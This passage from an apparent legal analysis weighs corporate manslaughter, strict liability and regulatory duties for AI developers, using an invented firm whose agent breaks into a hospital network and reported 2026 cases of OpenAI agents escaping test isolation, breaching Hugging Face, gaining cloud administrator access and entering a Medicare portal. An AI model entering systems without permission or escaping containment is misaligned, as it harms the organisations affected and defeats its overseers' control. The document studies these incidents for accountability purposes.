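How far Calder fell short depends on which evaluations were missing, so 60% is a poor measure of it. Calder left out the 20 evaluations on linked networks after its own trials had shown that the agent entered systems without permission. Leaving out 20 evaluations of the agent's speed would hardly have mattered.

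The 4% failure rate is eight times the limit, and Calder could not attribute it to chance. With 40 failures in 1,000 trials, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 2.9% to 5.4%. Two failures in 50 trials would also be 4%, but the true rate could then have been as low as the 0.5% limit, and repeating the test would have been sensible.

An expert would also have to explain what the rate meant in practice. Suppose that customers' agents came across 10,000 chances a week to enter a system without permission. A safeguard that failed 4% of the time would allow 400 intrusions a week, and one that just met Calder's limit would allow 50. Either most intrusions were harmless or the limit was too generous. The trials might also have been harder than ordinary use, since testers often build situations that tempt an agent to misbehave. Jurors would need to know what the agent did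 in the 40 failures, because opening a harmless file is much less serious than changing the settings on another organisation's equipment.

On these facts a jury would probably consider the breach gross. Calder knew the safeguard was failing but reduced the time to fix it. It then ignored two warnings and released the agent without testing the conditions in which failure would be most dangerous. As in *Lion Steel*, the company knew about a serious danger and failed to take affordable precautions. Calder's lawyers would point to the 30 finished evaluations and ask for the *Misra* direction, under which even serious errors of judgement are not enough. The unanswered warnings weaken that argument, because nobody at Calder seems to have made a judgement about them.

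### Section 8 and senior management

The 1974 Act may not cover a patient harmed by an agent. Even so, section 8 would let jurors consider Calder's framework, launch schedule and treatment of warnings as other relevant matters.

Evidence from earlier releases could make the case much stronger or weaker. If Calder had launched its last three models with evaluations unfinished, prosecutors could show that managers had come to accept the practice. If the head of evaluations normally answered warnings within a day but was in hospital that week, one unanswered message would be less damaging, though jurors might then ask why nobody was covering the job.

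The link to senior management would be easier to prove at Calder than at most large companies. The vice-president changed the launch date, which left the evaluations unfinished, and received one of the warnings. The head of evaluations probably counts as senior management too, because Calder's releases depend on the evaluation team's work. The chief executive might have approved the launch after reading a summary that left out the 4% result. That could help the chief executive personally, but it would not help Calder if the vice-president had written the summary.

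### Whether the breach caused the death

The prosecution's simplest argument would be that on the original schedule the agent would not yet have been on sale, so the patient would not have died that night. Courts are wary of this kind of reasoning because the fault itself must have caused the death. In *Dalloway* (1847), a man was driving a cart without holding the reins when a small child ran in front of the horse and died. The judge told jurors to convict only if the driver could have saved the child by using the reins.

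Prosecutors might instead argue that Calder should have met its own limit. But a safeguard that met the limit would still have failed in up to 0.5% of trials. Suppose that the better safeguard would have failed only in situations where Calder's also failed. It would have prevented seven of every eight failures:

(4% − 0.5%) ÷ 4% = 87.5%

On that estimate, the better safeguard would probably have saved the patient. A civil court could accept this as proof on the balance of probabilities, but a criminal jury might well have a reasonable doubt because of the one-in-eight chance that the safeguard would not have saved the patient.

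The prosecution could make a better argument from the unfinished evaluations. Experts could run them on a saved copy of the agent. If the agent repeatedly entered linked networks, the prosecution could argue that any careful company would have seen this result and blocked such access completely. That precaution would have protected the hospital regardless of the safeguard's failure rate.

Calder could not defend a civil claim by arguing that it would have released the agent anyway, as it had already ignored one bad result. In *Bolitho*, the case about the brain-damaged child, a doctor who had failed to attend said she would not have given the necessary treatment even if she had come. The House of Lords held that a defendant cannot escape liability by showing that it would have committed a second negligent act. A criminal court would have good reason to take the same view, because otherwise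 a company could use its own carelessness as a defence.

No human chose to attack the hospital, so Calder could not argue that someone else's free and informed decision broke the chain of causation. Mistakes by the contractor or the hospital would not excuse Calder either. The prosecution would still need medical evidence that a working alarm would have kept the patient alive longer.

### Proof beyond reasonable doubt

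Jurors must be sure of the gross breach, of senior management's part in it and of causation, so strong evidence on two of these cannot make up for weak evidence on the third. For example, if each were 90% likely and independent of the others, the chance that all three were true would be about 73%. That would be too low for a juror to be sure, although English courts don't express the criminal standard as a percentage.

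Calder's emails, test results and launch schedule would prove most of what it did and knew. Causation would be harder to prove, because it depends on experiments with a saved model and on medical opinion about a patient who was already ill. If the agent entered linked networks in nearly every repeated trial, a conviction would be a realistic prospect. If it did so in only one of 30 trials, the jury should probably acquit, even if jurors thought Calder had behaved disgracefully.

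### Changing one fact at a time

Small changes to the story can change the answer on gross breach.

| Change to the invented case | Is the breach gross? | Fact that decides it |
|---|---|---|
| None | Gross | Calder knew the safeguard was failing and ignored two warnings about it |
| Calder finished every evaluation, but the agent failed in a new way | Not gross | A careful tester would not have looked for that failure |
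| Calder investigated both warnings and reasonably rejected them | Arguable | Whether the investigation covered linked networks |
| Every rival's safeguard also failed in 4% of trials | Gross | Calder still ignored the warnings |

Suppose Calder had finished all 50 evaluations and the hospital had given the agent permission to update its software. The agent installs two updates, each harmless alone, which together freeze the heart monitors in a way no engineer had seen before. Calder's safeguard is still poor and the warnings are still unanswered, but both concern an agent entering systems without permission, and this one had permission. The Act requires the gross breach itself to cause the death, so the prosecution cannot combine serious carelessness about one danger with a death from another. Jurors should not expect precautions against a danger that careful people had not recognised, like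 the one in *Roe*, where nobody knew that disinfectant could seep into the anaesthetic. The answer might change if one of the warnings had described updates interfering with each other.

If Calder investigated the warnings, the quality of its reasons matters. Suppose a small team spends four days examining the 40 failures and finds that the agent only opened harmless files, and the head of evaluations explains this to both employees in writing. The 4% rate looks less alarming, and Calder can show that it made a real judgement. But the team examined only trials on isolated networks, and 20 evaluations remain unfinished, so jurors could reasonably disagree about whether four days' work justified the launch. An acquittal would be much more likely if the team had also tried the agent on several linked networks and seen no problem. If Calder had decided in advance that the launch date could not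 move, it could hardly claim to have rejected the warnings reasonably.

If every rival had the same failure rate, the 0.5% limit would look less achievable. Some rivals might still have taken more care than Calder by keeping their agents away from linked networks while they worked on the safeguard. Even if none had, Calder received specific warnings about its own agent and either did not read them or did not respond. Its rivals' results would be a good defence against the charge that its safeguard was unusually poor, but not against the charge that it ignored its staff. The case would be closer than before, and an expert witness from a rival might persuade some jurors to acquit.

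### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In 2026, agents at OpenAI broke into real organisations' systems. Neither OpenAI nor the affected organisations reported any deaths, so a charge of corporate manslaughter would fail. The incidents still show what evidence a developer might have of how it was managed, and how much could be missing even after months of disclosures. They happened during internal work, so the relevant decisions concerned testing and supervision, not a public release.

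| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| About late May | An internal OpenAI team saw agents using the internet without permission |
| 19 June, Australian time | An OpenAI agent entered a Medicare statistics portal |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity, and on-call staff let the test continue |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had entered its systems |
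| 19 July | Agents began a separate intrusion into OpenAI's own systems |
| 21 July | OpenAI said its models were responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI had recorded the Medicare incident internally |
| 26 August | OpenAI published a technical report on the Hugging Face intrusion |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed the agency responsible for Medicare |
| 28 September | OpenAI apologised to Australia |

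Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous agent had gained access to some internal datasets and several credentials. The company had found no evidence of tampering with its public models.

Five days later, OpenAI (2026) explained that its models had escaped from an isolated environment during a test of their hacking ability and searched Hugging Face's systems for the answers. OpenAI had reduced the models' tendency to refuse and switched off the filters it uses in public products to measure the most the models could do. One of the models was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

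Switching off safeguards for such a test can be reasonable, because a developer that left them on might underestimate a dangerous ability and release the model with too little protection. But switching them off makes isolating the test much more important, so jurors in a fatal case would concentrate on how OpenAI had designed and supervised that isolation.

OpenAI's technical report contains the most useful evidence about management, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). About a month before the 27 June alert, an internal team noticed agents getting onto the internet. OpenAI wrote that, with hindsight, "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". Its investigation also found that training had sometimes rewarded models for getting round their restrictions, which may have made them more likely to do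 it again.

The on-call staff's decision could be one mistake or part of a management failure, depending on what OpenAI had told them. If clear instructions required them to stop any test in which an agent left its permitted area, the company could blame their error. If nobody had told them about the agents seen in May, they were much like the captain of the *Herald*, who sailed because no one had reported a problem. Jurors would also want to know whether the staff had authority to stop an expensive test, and what had happened to colleagues who had stopped one.

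OpenAI mentions hindsight, and a month-old observation may have looked less important in June than it did after the intrusion. But the monitoring alert reached OpenAI before the intrusion, and staff considered it at the time, so a jury could ask whether they had responded properly without relying on hindsight.

The intrusion into OpenAI's own systems began three days after Hugging Face's announcement, and agents eventually gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure. If OpenAI already suspected its own models by then, a prosecutor would also ask why agents were still able to do this. If it did not, the prosecutor would ask how long a well-run company would have taken to make the connection. OpenAI says its security team discovered the unusual activity internally, but its July statement doesn't give the date.

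OpenAI responded with stricter controls on its systems, which it said would slow its research. It deactivated the prototype, restricted access to it, and brought in METR, the security company CrowdStrike and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversaw the review. These steps might show that senior managers took the incident seriously, but because they came after the original tests, they don't prove that those tests were well run. Alabama's attorney general has issued a subpoena as part of an investigation, and other states have asked OpenAI to preserve documents.

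Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta later said their models had also broken into real systems during testing. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) adds that, the day before its Hugging Face statement, OpenAI had described pausing another unreleased model after it escaped a test environment and posted on the code-sharing site GitHub. In a trial over harm that occurred in June 2026, the defence could use the other companies' incidents to argue that the whole industry had underestimated the danger. The same incidents would count against a company like Calder in November, because every frontier developer had notice by then.

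### The Medicare statistics portal

Services Australia runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament. OpenAI had assigned an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of a public model, failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency, then entered a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved both public and non-public data.

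Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage", according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence of access to patients' records.

This incident resembles the invented case more closely than the Hugging Face incident does, because OpenAI had asked the agent to do ordinary research rather than practise hacking. OpenAI's stated reason for removing safeguards from a hacking test would not obviously apply here. A jury in a fatal case would want to know who decided that this agent could work without safeguards, whether it was supposed to have access to live websites, and who was watching what it did.

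OpenAI found the incident during a review of what it described as billions of training and evaluation runs. It had recorded the details by 12 August but did not email Services Australia until 10 September, at least 29 days later. It wrote to an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and the agency's security team opened the email about a day and a half after it arrived. The prime minister's office and national cyber security officials learned of the incident nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

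OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and for its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). In October, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before telling anyone (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, 2026). Kwon said that it should have told those affected much sooner, even with partial information, and agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the intrusion by itself.

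The late notice would have limited relevance in a manslaughter case. It came after the agent had entered the portal, so it could not have caused any harm the agent did there. It would matter if somebody had died later because the agency didn't know that its portal was vulnerable. Otherwise, a prosecutor could use it only as evidence of how the company treated safety, and the defence would reply that it is normal to want to collect the facts first.

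The timing of the earlier warning signs also limits what they could prove. Stopping the test on 27 June might have prevented the intrusion into Hugging Face, but the agent had entered the Medicare portal about a week before. For the Medicare entry, a prosecutor would have to rely on what OpenAI knew before 19 June, such as the observations in May, and show that acting on them would have changed how the company supervised a research agent on a different kind of task.

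Jurors could not decide from public statements alone whether either incident involved a gross breach. They would need the internal messages about the May observations, the instructions for on-call staff, the approvals for running agents without safeguards, and evidence of what other developers did to isolate similar tests. They would also need to know which senior managers had set up these arrangements. The Safety and Security Committee's oversight of the later review does not show what the committee knew in June.

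### Common errors in applying the test

The most likely error is to infer gross fault from grave harm. In a 1988 experiment, Jonathan Baron and John Hershey described a surgeon's decision to operate and gave participants the odds of success. Participants rated the same decision as worse when they learned that the patient had died, even though the surgeon had the same information when deciding. Calder's conduct would have been equally careless if a passing nurse had saved the patient by chance. Jurors could guard against this error by asking whether they would still call the breach gross if the patient had survived. Similarly, the fact that no deaths were reported in Australia does not show that OpenAI had supervised its agent well.

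An assessor may also count one failing several times. Calder broke its framework by leaving its evaluations unfinished, so the breach and the unfinished evaluations are the same omission. The vice-president also received a warning with a request for more time before release, which is separate evidence that a senior manager had a chance to correct the problem.

An apology or a later improvement is not by itself proof of negligence. Kwon's statement that OpenAI's response was "not good enough" was about how it had notified people, and was not an admission that its testing fell far below a reasonable standard. In civil cases in England and Wales, the Compensation Act 2006 says that an apology is not by itself an admission of negligence. Judges have taken a similar view of new precautions since at least 1869, when Baron Bramwell called it barbarous to treat a railway's improvements after an accident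 as proof of earlier carelessness. An assessor who treated apologies and improvements as proof would give companies a reason to apologise less and to postpone repairs until after a trial.

A long list of disclosed incidents can be misleading, because a company that had never looked for incidents might have none to disclose. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents, and says it is spending over $500,000 a day to search its records for more. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had looked and found no unauthorised access to Australian government systems, which is better evidence than silence. To compare the companies fairly, an assessor would need to know how many agents each had run and how thoroughly each had searched.

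Assessors can also be too lenient by deciding that nobody is to blame because the agent acted by itself and no employee wanted it to enter a hospital or a government portal. Corporate manslaughter does not require anyone to have intended harm. An agent's unexpected action is a good defence only if the company had taken reasonable care over what the agent could reach, who was watching it and who could stop it.

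## Using the standard before anyone has died

If a nurse had saved the patient in the invented case, nobody could have charged Calder with corporate manslaughter, however badly it had managed its release. A legislature that wanted to cover such a case would have to draft a new offence or a regulatory duty. It would need to decide what triggers liability, how bad the conduct must be, who has to prove it, who judges it and what happens to a company that fails.

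### Death, serious incident or exposure to risk

Requiring a death reserves a grave accusation for serious cases, and whether someone has died is rarely in doubt. But it makes liability depend partly on luck, and it does nothing about a dangerous product until it has killed someone.

A statute could instead require a serious incident, such as a severe injury or an agent breaking into a hospital's network. Investigators would still have a definite event to examine and would not need medical evidence about how long a sick patient would have lived. Luck would still matter, because Calder's liability would depend on whether one of its customers happened to share a network with a hospital. Companies would also benefit from not noticing incidents, unless the statute required them to look for incidents.

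Health and safety law already punishes exposure to risk. In *R v Board of Trustees of the Science Museum* (1993), poorly maintained cooling towers in London could have spread the bacteria that cause legionnaires' disease. The Court of Appeal upheld the museum's conviction without proof that anyone had inhaled the bacteria, or even that they had escaped into the air. Under a similar rule, Calder would have broken the law on the day it launched its agent. A prosecutor could rely on the 40 failed trials and the missing evaluations, without having to show what a better safeguard would have done on one particular night.

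Every useful product exposes somebody to some risk, so the statute would need to set a minimum level of risk. In *Porter* (2008), a three-year-old boy jumped from steps in a school playground and later died in hospital. The Court of Appeal quashed the headmaster's conviction because the law requires a real risk, not a fanciful or hypothetical one. By the same reasoning, a developer should not be guilty just because someone might fall off a ladder that its chatbot recommended.

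Exposure to a real risk of death or serious injury is probably the best trigger for a frontier developer. It covers internal deployment as well as release, and it lets a regulator act before harm occurs. The statute should protect people in the United Kingdom wherever the company made its decisions, as the 2007 Act does.

### Four standards applied to the same company

The legislature must then choose how careful a company has to be. Three versions of Calder show how the main standards differ.

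As in the original case, the careless Calder rushes the launch, ignores two warnings and skips the evaluations on linked networks.

The middling Calder repairs the safeguard, finishes its evaluations and answers the warnings. It decides against a £300,000 trial launch with a few customers. Its analysts estimate that the trial would remove a one-in-twenty chance of one death.

The careful Calder holds the trial launch too, and takes every other precaution an expert would suggest. Its agent still injures a patient in a way nobody could have predicted.

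| Standard | Careless Calder | Middling Calder | Careful Calder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | Breach | Arguable, but probably no breach | No breach |
| Far below what is reasonable | Breach | No breach | No breach |
| Reasonably practicable | Breach | Probably a breach | No breach |
| Strict liability | Liable for any harm | Liable for any harm | Liable for any harm |

Only the middling Calder divides the standards that depend on fault. Judge Learned Hand, who decided the tugboat case, later suggested in *United States v Carroll Towing* (1947) that a company is negligent if a precaution costs less than the harm it would prevent, multiplied by the probability of that harm. British officials value preventing a road death at roughly £2 million when they plan road schemes. On that figure, the trial launch is worth:

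1/20 × £2,000,000 = £100,000

The trial costs three times as much as it is worth, so a reasonable company might decline it. English courts weigh the same considerations without a formula, and some judges might expect more when a life is at stake. Few people would say Calder fell far below a reasonable standard.

### "Reasonably practicable"

Section 3 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to run their businesses without exposing non-employees to health or safety risks, so far as is reasonably practicable. The leading explanation of "reasonably practicable" comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), in which a miner died when the unsupported side of an underground roadway collapsed. The Board argued that it could not afford to prop up every roadway in its mines. The Court of Appeal found against it because some stretches were more dangerous than others and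 the Board had not shown that supporting this one would have cost too much.

Lord Justice Asquith described the test as a pair of scales, with the risk on one side and the money, time and trouble needed to avoid it on the other. The owner must do the weighing before the accident, and may omit the precaution only if the burden of taking it is in "gross disproportion" to the risk. In *Edwards*, "gross" describes this disproportion, whereas in corporate manslaughter under the 2007 Act it describes the company's failing.

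*Edwards* gave no figure for gross disproportion. At the inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the 1980s, the Health and Safety Executive suggested that the cost might have to be about twice the benefit where the risk to the public was low, and ten times the benefit where it was high. A one-in-twenty chance of a death is a high risk, so the middling Calder should probably have spent the £300,000.

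The test is much harder to apply to dangers whose probability nobody knows. Suppose two experts estimate the chance of an accident that would kill 10,000 people. One puts it at one in a thousand, or ten expected deaths, valued at £20 million. The other puts it at one in a million, or 0.01 expected deaths, valued at £20,000. Even with a factor of ten, the first estimate could justify spending £200 million on a precaution and the second only £200,000.

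### How far the Health and Safety Executive's remit reaches

Section 3 applies well beyond factories. In 2007, a jury convicted the Metropolitan Police under it after officers shot Jean Charles de Menezes, whom they had mistaken for a suicide bomber. A prosecutor might therefore argue that section 3 already covers a developer whose model endangers the public.

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) describes a narrower role for itself. It says it regulates AI that affects safety in the workplaces it oversees, AI in the design, manufacture and supply of workplace machinery and equipment, and, more generally, AI that affects its role in protecting "people and places". Employers must assess the risks of using AI at work, including cyber security threats, and reduce them so far as is reasonably practicable. HSE says the 1974 Act applies whatever technology employers use, because the Act sets goals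 and lets them choose the methods.

That would suit a warehouse robot or an AI system that controls a chemical plant, but it would be a strange basis for supervising a chatbot that talks to teenagers at home. HSE would not be the obvious investigator of the harm at Calder's hospital either, because the Care Quality Commission has led on most cases of harm to patients in England since 2015. The 1974 Act also applies mainly within Great Britain, so a developer that trained, tested and released its model from California could argue that section 3 did not cover it.

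Parliament could solve the last problem by extending the Act, but HSE would also need staff who understood frontier models. It would be simpler to copy the section 3 duty into an AI statute and have a specialist regulator enforce it.

### Strict liability

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was. American courts apply this rule to "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as blasting with explosives. The Future of Life Institute proposed in 2024 that the United States treat advanced AI development the same way.

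Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, makes the fullest case for this in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). In a negligence claim, the injured person must usually identify a precaution the company should have taken. Weil points out that nobody yet knows how to make the most advanced models reliably safe, so a company could take every known precaution and still impose a large risk on others. If it had to pay for the resulting harm anyway, it would have a reason to invent better precautions or to wait. In *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), the economist Steven Shavell had made the general point that negligence encourages people to be careful but does not discourage them from doing too much of a dangerous activity.

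No court can collect damages for a disaster that bankrupts the developer or kills the people who would have sued. Weil therefore proposes adding punitive damages to smaller accidents that reveal the same danger. Suppose a release has a 2% chance of causing a £10 million accident, and the same weakness creates an expected £5 million of harm from disasters too large for anyone to compensate. A court could add £250 million to the damages for the smaller accident:

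2% × £250 million = £5 million

The company would then face the full expected cost of its decision before releasing the model. Weil would also require developers to carry insurance, so that insurers would examine the risk as well.

The calculation needs an estimate of how likely the disaster was, and even specialists disagree about that. Weil's plan would also need legislation, because American courts usually require malicious or reckless conduct before awarding punitive damages, and English courts award them only in a few kinds of case. English common law has little strict liability to build on. In *Transco v Stockport* (2003), the House of Lords narrowed the old rule about dangerous things escaping from land and said that it did not cover personal injury.

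A different reply is that developers don't receive all the benefits of their models. If a model helps a university find a new antibiotic, most of the value goes to patients. A company that had to pay for all the harm but received only part of the benefit might hold back a model that would benefit the public overall. Governments could correct this by subsidising valuable uses, although they would have to predict which uses deserved the money. Parliament reached a compromise for nuclear power in the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, which makes operators liable without fault but caps what they pay.

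*The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025), from the American policy group ARI, compares liability with two alternatives. Developers could receive immunity in exchange for outside audits and disclosure, or a no-fault scheme could compensate victims without a lawsuit. A no-fault scheme would help a bereaved family quickly, but would do little to change developers' behavior unless careless companies paid more into it.

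Strict liability is a good way to compensate people, but it judges management poorly because the careless and careful Calders would owe the same damages for the same injury. The court would never need to ask why the careless one had ignored its staff. A legislature could adopt strict liability for civil claims and keep a fault test for punishment.

### Who has to prove it

The prosecution must prove every element of corporate manslaughter. Under section 40 of the 1974 Act, however, once the prosecution has proved that an employer exposed people to a risk, the employer must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. In *Davies* (2002), the Court of Appeal held that this did not breach the right to a fair trial, partly because employers know more than prosecutors about what precautions were possible.

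The same reasoning applies more strongly to frontier developers, because they hold most of the evidence about their models. *Liability Rules and Standards*, from the US government agency NTIA, notes that people may find it hard to prove, or even to recognise, that an AI system harmed them. It would be fair to ask the middling Calder to justify its decision about the trial launch, because it has the estimates and the emails.

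However, a jury that could not decide whether a precaution was practicable would have to convict. That is acceptable for an offence that mainly keeps businesses up to standard. It would be much less acceptable if a conviction meant that the company had behaved appallingly. The prosecution should have to prove that accusation.

Another model is the Bribery Act 2010, under which a company commits an offence if someone acting for it pays a bribe, unless the company proves that it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. The Australian government is considering a similar "failure to prevent" offence for AI. *澳洲擬祭刑責防範 AI 危害 未設防線恐涉犯罪* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, says a developer would have to prove its precautions. It also says that the Bribery Act requires a person to have committed a crime first, while the Australian offence would begin with the AI model's harmful behaviour. The drafters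 would therefore have to define "harmful" themselves.

### Who decides

Jurors are well suited to judging whether a company behaved disgracefully, but less suited to deciding what chance of a disaster a developer may accept. In November 2026, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that decisions about acceptable risks must ultimately rest with the government, which answers to Parliament.

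Ministers or a regulator could set limits in advance, so that developers would know them before releasing anything and jurors would consider only whether a company had fallen far below them. But a regulator might rely too heavily on the companies it supervised, since few other people understand the technology. The committee warns that the government cannot manage AI safety without assembling the right skills.

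AISI already has many of those skills, but developers might show it their models less freely if it became the regulator and could fine them. The committee says that voluntary cooperation and access to talent have made AISI's work possible, and that both need protection. A separate regulator could take AISI's advice and have its own legal power to demand access.

In a memo of 3 December, the US Department of Justice said it would not act as a "general regulator" of AI but would prosecute crimes under existing law, according to Smalley (2026), *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*. The memo also refers to White House guidance that companies should have rigorous internal controls and quickly find and fix problems. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that several senators from both parties went further, calling for makers and users of advanced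 models to face civil and criminal liability when those models are misused.

### Proposals in Westminster

*Guardrails for growth*, which the Commons committee published on 18 November 2026, says that the United Kingdom has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. It identifies ten gaps, including that developers need not produce evidence of safety before a release, that nobody independently verifies their claims, and that the government has no power to restrict or halt deployment. The gaps after release include the lack of compulsory incident reporting, inadequate liability and redress, and weak protection for whistleblowers.

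The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee suggests that Britain may need five approaches at once, including "a statutory duty requiring AI developers to prevent harm". The others are targeted rules for known risks, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for people who misuse models, and an international convention.

A duty to prevent harm is the closest of the five to a management failure standard, but its effect would depend heavily on its wording. Read literally, it would make a developer liable for every harm, as strict liability does. With the words "so far as is reasonably practicable" added, it would resemble section 3 of the 1974 Act. If it covered only conduct "far below" what was reasonable, it would not apply to the middling Calder. The duty also needs the definitions of harms and acceptable risks that the committee raises separately, because a company cannot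 know how much prevention is enough until someone tells it.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026) found that powerful developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the businesses that use their systems, even though those businesses are often less able to identify risks. It called for an AI Bill, a new regulator and strong sanctions. A new statute could prevent developers from signing away their duty by contract.

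Neither report changes the law, and the government is free to reject both.

### Proposals in Canberra

Australia's government has gone further towards legislation. On 10 November 2026 it accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review it ordered after an OpenAI agent entered the Medicare statistics portal. It published the recommendations but not the findings behind them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review itself creates no new duty.

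Recommendation 8 is for officials to explore two changes to the criminal law, which the government could combine. One would create criminal penalties for "egregious regulatory non-compliance". The other would create an offence for a company whose model engages in harmful conduct if the company "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm* describes the second as a world first.

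The penalties for egregious non-compliance would be close to the "far below" test without the death. Their content would come from six duties that the government plans to place on frontier developers. Bot Mutiny lists them:

- keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment;
- identify and manage the serious risks of their models;
- notify the government of incidents rapidly;
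- allow independent evaluation;
- maintain and publish safety and security frameworks;
- respond to new standards as the technology changes.

All six concern how a company runs itself, and a regulator could check them before any accident. A jury could then compare the company with something firmer than general expectations.

The "failure to prevent" offence depends more on events, because it requires harmful conduct by a model. A badly run developer would not be liable until its model did something harmful. It would then be guilty if it had not taken reasonable steps, which sounds more like ordinary negligence than a gross breach. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said that nobody should be able to argue that "someone didn't know the computer was loaded". The offence would rule out that excuse, but only if "harmful conduct" had a clear meaning. The Medicare incident shows that the term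 is difficult to define. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the incident minor in terms of personal privacy, and did not directly answer when asked whether it would have broken the proposed laws.

A new regulator would enforce the six duties with significant penalties. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027, but EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) reports that it has set no date. The government also wants AI companies to invest in the country, and The Queenslander's *Good cop, bad cop* (2026) describes a difficult balance between attracting that investment and regulating the companies.

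### Fines

The Sentencing Council, which writes guidelines for judges in England and Wales, bases fines for corporate manslaughter on turnover. The largest ordinary category begins at a turnover of only £50 million a year. For the more serious cases in that category, the starting point is £7.5 million and the range is £4.8 million to £20 million. An early guilty plea would normally reduce a £7.5 million fine to £5 million.

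These sums could put a roofing firm out of business but would have little effect on the largest developers. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of about $350 billion in 2024. A £20 million fine (about $26 million) would equal about 40 minutes of that revenue. If the EU's ceiling of 3% of turnover applied to the whole group, it would allow a fine of about $10.5 billion, roughly 400 times as much.

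The guideline allows British judges to go above the range when a company's turnover very greatly exceeds the threshold, and there is no maximum fine for corporate manslaughter. The fine must have "a real economic impact" on managers and shareholders. In a pollution case, *R v Thames Water Utilities* (2015), the Court of Appeal said that the worst offences by very large companies could justify fines of up to a year's profit before tax, even if that exceeded £100 million. No court has yet fined an organisation that much for corporate manslaughter.

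The guideline also tells judges to add any measurable profit from the offence, including costs that the company avoided. For Calder, that would mean the profit from three extra weeks of sales. This is sensible, but it would not make the fine an adequate deterrent by itself. Suppose that rushing a launch earns a company £60 million and that prosecutors win one such case in ten. If the court took back the profit and added £20 million, the average cost of rushing would be:

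1/10 × (£60 million + £20 million) = £8 million

A company that cared only about money would still rush unless the total penalty exceeded £600 million or the chance of punishment rose. A duty that a regulator can enforce without a death helps mainly by raising that chance. Judges already sentence companies for risk alone under the separate guideline on health and safety offences, which sets fines of up to £10 million according to the harm risked.

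Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, thinks fines cannot work on companies this wealthy and that the people in charge should be criminally liable. Section 37 of the 1974 Act already lets courts convict a director whose consent, connivance or neglect led to a company's offence, and imprison them for up to two years. An AI statute could copy it. But executives who fear prison may avoid learning about problems, so the new section would have to cover neglect as well as knowledge.

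### Publicity and remedial orders

A judge should ordinarily order an organisation convicted of corporate manslaughter to publicise its conviction, the details of the offence and the fine. One aim is to inform shareholders. News organisations would report the conviction of a famous AI company anyway, so the order would add little unless it made the company publish facts it would rather leave out. A notice that customers saw when they opened the product would have more effect than a page on the company's website.

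Remedial orders, which require the organisation to correct its failings, could be more useful. Under the guideline, an order must be specific enough to enforce, so "Improve your safety culture" would be too vague. An order not to release an agent until the company has finished the evaluations on linked networks would be specific enough, but it might not suit the company's next agent if that agent worked differently. A regulator can keep revising its requirements as the technology changes, but a court cannot keep rewriting its order.

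Under the 2007 Act, both orders come only after a conviction, which may be years after the release. By then Calder might have replaced the agent several times.

### A power to stop a release

The 1974 Act contains a much quicker remedy. Under section 22, an inspector who believes that an activity involves a risk of serious personal injury can serve a prohibition notice, which can stop the activity at once. The company may appeal to a tribunal, but it must normally obey in the meantime.

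Such a power would have been the best response to Calder. A regulator that saw the 4% failure rate could have stopped the launch, or limited it to customers whose networks were not linked to anyone else's. It would not have needed to prove that senior managers were at fault or that anyone would die.

The regulator would sometimes be wrong, and a month's pause on a model that finds software flaws might leave hospitals open to attack for a month longer. A statute could limit a first notice to 30 days, require written reasons, and let the company win its appeal by producing better evidence. In the *Chevron North Sea* case (2018), an inspector stopped people using corroded stairs to an offshore helicopter deck, and the company later had the metal tested and found it strong enough. The Supreme Court held that the tribunal could consider those tests. A developer could similarly answer a notice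 by completing the missing evaluations.

A lawsuit already before an American court seeks to block further development of the most advanced AI models, not just one release. Public Citizen and other non-profits filed it in San Francisco on 12 November 2026 against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings by the companies' own leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

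A management failure standard would not support such a broad order. The leaders' warnings show that they knew of a general danger, but a court applying this standard would have to examine each company's precautions separately. The claimants might reply that no available precaution is good enough. That is an argument for banning the activity, which is a decision for a legislature more than for a judge assessing how well one company is run.

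### A serious offence with a lower duty beneath it

A legislature could keep the "far below" standard for the worst conduct and cover less serious failures with a duty to do what is reasonably practicable.

| | Lower duty | Serious offence |
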